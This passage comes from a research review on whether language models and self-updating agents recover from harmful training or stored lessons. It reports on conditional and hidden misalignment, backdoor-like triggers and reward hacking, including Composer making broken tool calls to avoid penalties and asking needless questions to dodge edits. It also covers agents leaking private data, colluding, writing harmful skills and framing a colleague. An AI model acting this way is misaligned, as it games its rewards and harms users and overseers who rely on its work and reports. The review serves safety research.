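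The experiment doesn't fully separate a tendency to revert to pretrained behaviour from the effect of the unsafe examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data would be a cleaner test, and Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even such data weakened a model's safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual examples, and argues that those least like what the model would have said are most likely to trigger the reversion.

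Rao and colleagues found that their model needed smaller updates to learn safe advice than risky advice, which they read as possible resistance to misalignment. Its developers had already trained it to behave well, so long training in good behaviour may also pull a model towards that behaviour.

### Damage that standard tests miss

A model can pass the usual tests after corrective training and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions such as how to make a quick buck. When a system prompt told it to write its answers to the same questions as strings in the programming language Python, the rate of misaligned answers was ten times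 higher, at 0.41 per cent. GPT-4o without the bad training gave none.

That rate is low, but if it held, a model that answered a million such prompts would give about 4,000 misaligned answers. The repair also took 10,000 good examples, far more than the 120 that seemed sufficient in the OpenAI experiment. That experiment didn't use Dubiński and colleagues' coding prompt, so it could have missed similar leftover misalignment.

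Mixing good and bad examples together did much more to hide the damage than to remove it. When 20 per cent of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. With the coding prompt, the figure was 22.3 per cent. The same happened when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set in which every fish recipe, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

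An attacker's examples will usually be mixed with many good ones in a real dataset, so the damage may be of this hidden kind. Training on good data afterwards seems to work better than mixing it with the bad data, but operators would need to test the repaired model with prompts that resemble the bad data, which will be difficult if they don't know what that data looked like. Features inside the model might help. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in their tests.

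In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported results from training closer to what AI companies actually do. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. According to Dubiński and colleagues, ordinary training on human feedback afterwards left misalignment that appeared only in certain contexts.

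Other researchers have had mixed success in reproducing the initial misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute got open models to cheat consistently, but how much the models misbehaved in other ways varied. In one setting, the worst versions of a small Olmo model framed a colleague for misconduct in up to 71 per cent of test runs, while a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, became less misaligned overall than it had been before training. Findings about training bad behaviour out of one model may therefore not apply to another, which may not have learned the same behaviour.

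### Protection in advance

Another approach, inoculation prompting, changes what a model learns from bad training. During training, developers tell the model that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. When the prompt called cheating acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the same method.

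An inoculation prompt can become a trigger for misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under such a prompt. When they later used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6 per cent of the answers were misaligned if the training answers had come from another model, and 11.6 per cent if they had come from GPT-4.1 itself.

Inoculation prompting also requires control over the training, which a developer may not have if someone else trains the model later. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to give Llama a lasting belief beforehand that cheating is a useful way for developers to find flaws. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents, such as news articles, that presented cheating this way. The model then spoke favourably of cheating and kept this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores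 were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, despite their positive message, strengthened the model's association between cheating and misbehaviour. Their result also matters for tests of recovery, because a repaired model's answers may look right but poorly predict how it will respond to the next round of bad training. To test that, researchers would need to deliberately expose a copy of the repaired model to bad training again.

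### Retraining on users every few hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its programming model Composer on the reactions of live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, checks the new version for serious regressions and releases it. The company first used this approach for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab learned from which suggestions users accepted and handled over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain).

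In a trial with Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. But Composer also learned two bad behaviours from live training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which a model reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with a broken call, and Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a successful attempt earned 1 and a failure earned −1. On a task with a 30 per cent chance of success, an honest attempt would earn −0.4 on average, while a broken call would count as 0. Cursor's staff corrected this by counting broken calls as bad examples. With the same numbers, a broken call would then earn −1, less than the average for an honest attempt.

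The second habit was asking questions to avoid risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking the user to clarify instead. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing. Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate.

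No attacker caused the fault in GPT-4o or the one in Cursor's model, and under the old rewards, more exposure to users would have reinforced both. OpenAI had repaired GPT-4o by going back to an earlier model. Cursor instead changed the rewards and kept training, so the same live feedback could help repair the fault. This is convenient when new versions appear every five hours, but each version builds on the last, so a fault that nobody notices can pass from one to the next.

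Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulated training, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. They treat each exploit as a bug report. This check works best when users can see that something is wrong. A programmer usually finds out fairly soon whether code runs, and a model can't change that result by being agreeable. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit their job may give flattering advice a thumbs-up long before learning whether it was good.

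## Do agents that store their own lessons correct themselves?

Some agents learn without changing the weights of their language model. After a task, the agent stores a memory of what happened, a rule in its own instructions, a piece of code, or a step-by-step procedure known as a skill. It reads this material before later tasks. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such system, which compresses records of past runs into reusable workflow rules.

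A bad stored lesson should be easier to fix than damage to a model's weights, because a person can open the file and delete it. But someone first has to notice that the lesson is bad, and the agent may have stopped collecting the evidence against it.

### How a lucky success becomes a rule

Suppose a coding agent runs a slow set of tests on every change before submitting it. Its changes work, but the tests make it miss the deadline on 5 per cent of its tasks. One day it skips the tests on a small change, nothing breaks, and the user thanks it for being quick. The agent stores the lesson that small changes don't need tests, reads it before the next task, and skips the tests again.

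When the agent skips tests, 20 per cent of its changes break something. The faults usually surface weeks later in someone else's work, and users report only a tenth of them to the agent. Its records therefore show a success rate of 98 per cent without tests and 95 per cent with them, although the true rates are 80 and 95 per cent. Each further task makes skipping tests look better, and the agent no longer runs the tests that would have exposed the faults.

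The greedy restaurant app got stuck because it stopped trying the better option. This agent uses the worse option all the time but stays stuck because it doesn't see most of the failures. If users reported more than a quarter of the faults, skipping tests would have the worse record, and an agent that compared the two records would go back to testing.

Deleting the rule may not be enough. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a loop they call error reproduction, in which a stored rule influences what the agent does, the agent records those runs, and it later draws new rules from the records. In the example, deleting the rule still leaves records of dozens of runs without tests that appeared to succeed, so the agent may well write the rule again. Resetting a recommender's model without clearing its log failed for the same reason. Wang and colleagues found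 associations between older and newer lessons that fit this account, but they don't show that one caused the other.

### Five easy problems

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested how quickly a record of successes without a tool changes an agent. Their agent solved mathematical problems either by reasoning alone, which took 0.2 off its score, or with a coding tool, which took off 0.7. A correct answer added 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. If both methods solve an easy problem, the agent scores 1.0 by reasoning alone and 0.5 with the tool. On a hard problem, the tool gives a higher expected score if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

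In round $r$ the agent attempted $r$ easy problems and then a set of hard ones. Its earlier choices and rewards stayed in its prompt. The table shows how often it used the tool on the hard problems, and how many it solved at the start and at the end.

| Model | Tool use, round 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Solved, round 0 | Solved, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 53% | 38% | 33% | 27% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
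| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59% | 59% | 45% | 37% | 38% | 29% | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57% | 41% | 33% | 27% | 22% | 17% | 59% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 48% | 45% | 46% | 50% | 47% | 33% | 26% |

Before the experiment began, Han and colleagues encouraged sensible tool use with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Only this training updated the models' weights. It raised tool use by 12 to 14 percentage points at the start, but by round 5 the DPO model was only 4 points above the untrained one and the GRPO model was 8 points below it. By then, both also solved slightly fewer hard problems than the untrained model.

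Since the weights never changed during the rounds, erasing the history would bring back the behaviour of round 0. Han and colleagues didn't test whether the agent would recover if it kept its history but started receiving rewards for hard problems too. It might, because those rewards would favour the tool whenever it helped enough. It's also unclear how much the rewards mattered. A prompt full of solutions reached without a tool could discourage tool use simply because language models tend to continue a pattern.

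### Strategies that spread by imitation

In a second experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B repeatedly chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did, while the other agents kept what they had. After each of three rounds, every agent saw what all the others had chosen and the outcome.

When success required four colluders, the initial rate of collusion was 77 per cent for the untrained model. Training meant to prevent collusion lowered this to 57 per cent with DPO and 36 per cent with GRPO, but rates rose again as the agents saw that colluding benefited them. In one run with the GRPO model, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

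When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often to almost nothing by the third round. The agents corrected themselves without intervention because they all saw the strategy fail immediately. The coding agent in the earlier example had no such feedback. As with committed minorities, the outcome depended on whether enough agents adopted the strategy early, although here the researchers set the required number.

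The effect of training lasted better in a third test, where eight agents negotiated over a number that some wanted to raise and others to lower. Han and colleagues counted a violation whenever an agent failed to move its proposal in the direction its side wanted. Over six rounds, violations became more common in the untrained Qwen model and GPT-4.1-mini but stayed rare after DPO. The training had used 24 scenarios of the same kind as the 87 test scenarios, which may explain why the effect lasted.

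### Useful rules in the wrong place

A lesson can be right for the task that produced it and still do harm elsewhere. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gave a personal assistant access to a fictional user's files, including emails, bank records and medical appointments. In each of 48 sequences, the assistant first did ordinary tasks and could rewrite one part of itself (its instructions, memory or tools). Das and colleagues then stopped the updates and gave it tasks that would reveal unsafe behaviour. A second assistant that had never updated itself took the same tests.

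One assistant, running on Grok 4.3, wrote itself a permanent rule to include full insurance numbers in all benefits and insurance paperwork. Later the user asked for a casual note to a friend about being late for dinner, and the assistant put the insurance numbers, a bank account number and the balance in it. The user had asked for such details, so the rule wasn't the only cause, but the assistant handled the same request safely without the rule. In another case, an assistant built a tool that hid private information only on request, when it should have hidden it by default.

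Across three models, the self-updating assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests (44 per cent) and the fixed ones failed none. The self-updating assistants also completed more tasks, 47 per cent compared with 36. The zero needs some care, because Das and colleagues started with tests that the fixed assistant had passed, then reworded them to find cases where only the self-updating one failed. Over all the wordings they tried, the self-updating assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and the fixed ones failed 833 (24 per cent). That gap is far too large to be chance, but these wordings also came from a search for failures, so neither percentage estimates how often such assistants fail in ordinary use.

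In the 720 tests, assistants that changed their tools had the highest failure rate, at 56 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for those that changed their instructions and 37 per cent for those that changed their memory. Failure rates also varied by model, from 30 per cent for GPT 5.6 Luna to 61 per cent for Kimi K2.5.

While learning, the assistants received feedback on whether they had completed a task but not on whether they had done it safely, so there was no reason to expect more practice under those conditions to remove an unsafe rule. The updates also stopped before the safety tests, so the benchmark can't show whether an assistant would have dropped a rule after seeing the harm the rule caused.

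### Lessons that outlive their tasks

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, tested what happens to agents' old lessons when their tasks change. They gave agents running on Gemini 3.6 Flash four streams of tasks, in blocks of 50, without announcing when a new block began. Three methods updated the agents. GEPA rewrites a section of the agent's instructions, Meta-Harness can edit its instructions, memory, skills and control code, and ReasoningBank stores a memory of each task and retrieves the one that seems most similar to the current task. The last three columns show the change in accuracy from the start to the end of each stream, in percentage points, averaged over its kinds of task.

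| What changed between blocks | Tasks | GEPA | Meta-Harness | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The topic | Questions about three databases | −1.7 | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| The right procedure | Requests with missing details, then complete requests | +4.5 | +4.8 | +4.5 |
| The whole domain | Science experiments, then requests, then a database | +6.2 | +1.6 | +2.6 |
| All of these | Two databases, then both kinds of request | +5.8 | +0.8 | +2.8 |

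The second stream is the most informative about stale lessons. In its first block, users left out necessary details and the agent had to ask for them. In its second, users supplied everything, and the agent did worse when it asked needless questions. With GEPA, the agent initially asked for missing details less than 6 per cent of the time. This rose to 30 per cent after the first block and fell to 11 per cent after the second. Over the second block, its accuracy gain on incomplete requests shrank from 15.5 points to 2.5. The agent had replaced one lesson with its opposite, when it needed to learn which requests each lesson applied to.

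ReasoningBank kept the old memories, but this didn't help much because complete and incomplete requests look so similar that it retrieved a memory of the wrong kind for about half of them. Its gain on incomplete requests fell from 12.5 to 4.5 points. Meta-Harness kept its gain on incomplete requests only because it rejected at least half of the proposed changes, and it ended slightly worse on complete requests than it began.

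All the feedback in these streams was honest. If the first block had been an attack, the same overwriting would have counted as recovery, and 50 honest tasks would have undone most of the damage to the GEPA agent. But such recovery depends on the honest tasks resembling the corrupted ones. In the third stream, GEPA added new sections to its instructions and kept all six sections on science experiments word for word through 100 tasks on other subjects. A false lesson about science experiments might survive in the same way until the agent did them again. In the fourth stream, however, GEPA condensed seven sections on databases into one, and the agent lost everything it had gained on the second database.

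Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested more directly whether agents revise a rule, using simulated financial markets. The market followed one pattern for three episodes, then a changed pattern for two more. They tested each agent on the changed market before and after it had seen evidence of the change. None of the nine methods they tried helped an agent adapt reliably better than one that stored nothing.

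A method that draws a rule from a single episode had the best average after both episodes. A method that draws one only when several episodes support it did slightly worse than the agent that stored nothing. This would fit the pattern that systems that are easy to mislead are also easy to correct. But the differences could be due to chance, and two episodes may be too few for any method to drop a rule that had worked three times.

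### When the harmful tasks stop

Researchers have measured how agents get into bad states far better than how they get out. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to disturbing an agent and then removing the disturbance. It used 25 sequences of 21 tasks each. In the first 18 tasks, groups of three harmful tasks alternated with groups of three related harmless ones, and the agent updated its library of skills after each group. The last three tasks were harmless, and the agent carried only the library into them.

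Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent software and learning method, all with the same language model. Every combination wrote some skills that contained a harmful step. In the last three tasks, 19 retrieved such a skill and 15 did harm, although no one had asked them to. When the researchers replaced the earlier harmful tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm at the end fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent. This is close to a comparison with an undisturbed copy of the agent, and it shows that the earlier tasks caused most of the harm.

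For two of the combinations, the team also varied the order of the tasks. Some agents did all nine harmful tasks first and then nine harmless ones, with three further updates to the library, while others did the harmful tasks last. Both groups had a similar rate of harm in the final session, so the nine harmless tasks had apparently repaired little or nothing. Mixing harmful and harmless tasks within each update also made little difference.

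This makes sense if the skills were otherwise useful. A skill with a harmful step can still get the job done, so succeeding at a run of harmless tasks gives the agent no reason to rewrite it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, fifty honest tasks did displace GEPA's earlier lesson, but that lesson made the agent fail at the new tasks.

In the same two combinations, most of the rise in harm came with the first three harmful tasks. Harm in the final session was 16 per cent with no harmful tasks, 35 per cent after three and 41 per cent after nine. The 16 per cent is well above the 1.5 per cent average in the harmless control, so these figures may not apply to other agents. Nine tasks is also a short recovery period. Mao and colleagues measured harm once at the end of each sequence, not at intervals after the harmful tasks stopped, so their results don't show how long recovery takes.

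### Deleting and reviewing lessons

The simplest way for an agent to avoid stale lessons is to store no lessons. Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of agent that both kept past records. One kind stored the lessons it drew from those records, while the other drew new lessons for each task and then discarded them.

| Model | Test | Lessons stored | Lessons discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household tasks | 27% | 55% |
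| Llama-4-Scout | Online shopping | 34% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household tasks | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Online shopping | 47% | 54% |

On the household tasks, Llama succeeded 29 per cent of the time with no memory and slightly less often with stored lessons. The agents in this experiment drew their own lessons, and nobody was trying to mislead the agents. Discarding lessons leaves the records in place, so an error can still return through them.

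Pruning a store of lessons was less successful. AutoRefine, a method that prunes and refines its stored lessons, won one of six comparisons with an agent that simply kept its lessons, tied one and lost four. AutoRefine also retrieves and writes lessons differently, so pruning may not explain the losses.

Agents can instead be stricter about what they store in memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared agents for driving tasks with one whose memory contained only correct examples. Agents that stored every run or selected runs loosely fell further behind it as they ran. An agent that selected runs strictly started behind it but overtook it after about 2,000 runs.

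Developers tend to be cautious about deletion. The starting instructions for one system, *MemSkill* (2026), allow the agent to delete a memory only when the evidence is explicit, and tell it to do nothing when in doubt. This prevents one misleading message from deleting good memories. It also protects bad ones, because an agent that follows a bad rule may rarely see explicit evidence against it.

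Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, a fuller review system. A second model scores the risk of each new skill, and another step removes the parts that look harmful. Later, the agent prefers skills with a good record and low risk, and SafeEvolve retires a skill once it has contributed to enough harm. A gentler version, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on harmless tasks. The table covers two learning methods on one agent, and each row is based on 150 final tasks.

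| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Did harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 21% | 53% |
| Same controls, judged by usefulness only | 31% | 8% | 72% |
| SecureClaw | 25% | 5% | 60% |
| SafeEvolve | 9% | 4% | 41% |
| SafeEvolve without retirement | 17% | 5% | 61% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11% | 5% | 52% |

SafeEvolve reduced the number of harmful outcomes from 32 to 6, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Most of that loss came from retiring skills. Without retirement, the agent completed 20 percentage points more tasks and did harm in only two more cases. With SecureClaw, a set of security rules from another developer, the agent did harm in seven cases and completed more tasks than with either full version of SafeEvolve. But it still retrieved an unsafe skill in a quarter of the final tasks. The harmful steps were still in the library, so the harm might return if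 someone switched the rules off.

Blocking harmful output has the same weakness. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning before the model answered. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when the fault was inside a tool, because the reasoning could look harmless until the tool ran.

Testing updates before accepting them can block corrections as well as damage. Lin and colleagues compared an agent that accepted changes to its skills freely with one that accepted only those that passed a test. The test cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, but raised the share of cases in which the agent missed a better version from zero to 16.5 per cent. The test results agreed with later performance only 56 per cent of the time, about the same as without the safeguard. The test reduced harm mainly by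 letting fewer changes through, so an agent that acquired a bad skill before the test was in place could find that skill harder to replace.

An operator who keeps old versions of a system can restore one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Many systems make this difficult because, according to *EvoArena* (2026), they usually merge memory into its latest state, which can hide what an update replaced and why. *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* proposes logging every change and its origin so that people can audit and reverse changes.

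A log of this kind would also help reduce error reproduction. Wang and colleagues label each record with the stored rules the agent was given at the time, and the labels remain after the rules are gone. They use the labels for analysis, but an operator could use them to find the records made under a bad rule and delete them along with the rule.

Nobody in these studies cleaned up a corrupted library and then tracked the agent's behavior. SafeEvolve and SecureClaw were already running when the harmful tasks arrived, so their results measure protection rather than repair. To measure repair, researchers could corrupt three copies of the same agent, leave the first copy's library alone, delete the unsafe skills from the second, and delete both the unsafe skills and the records made while using them from the third. They could then give all three a few hundred harmless tasks. Testing for harm every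 few tasks would show whether the first copy recovers without intervention and whether the second relearns the deleted skills.
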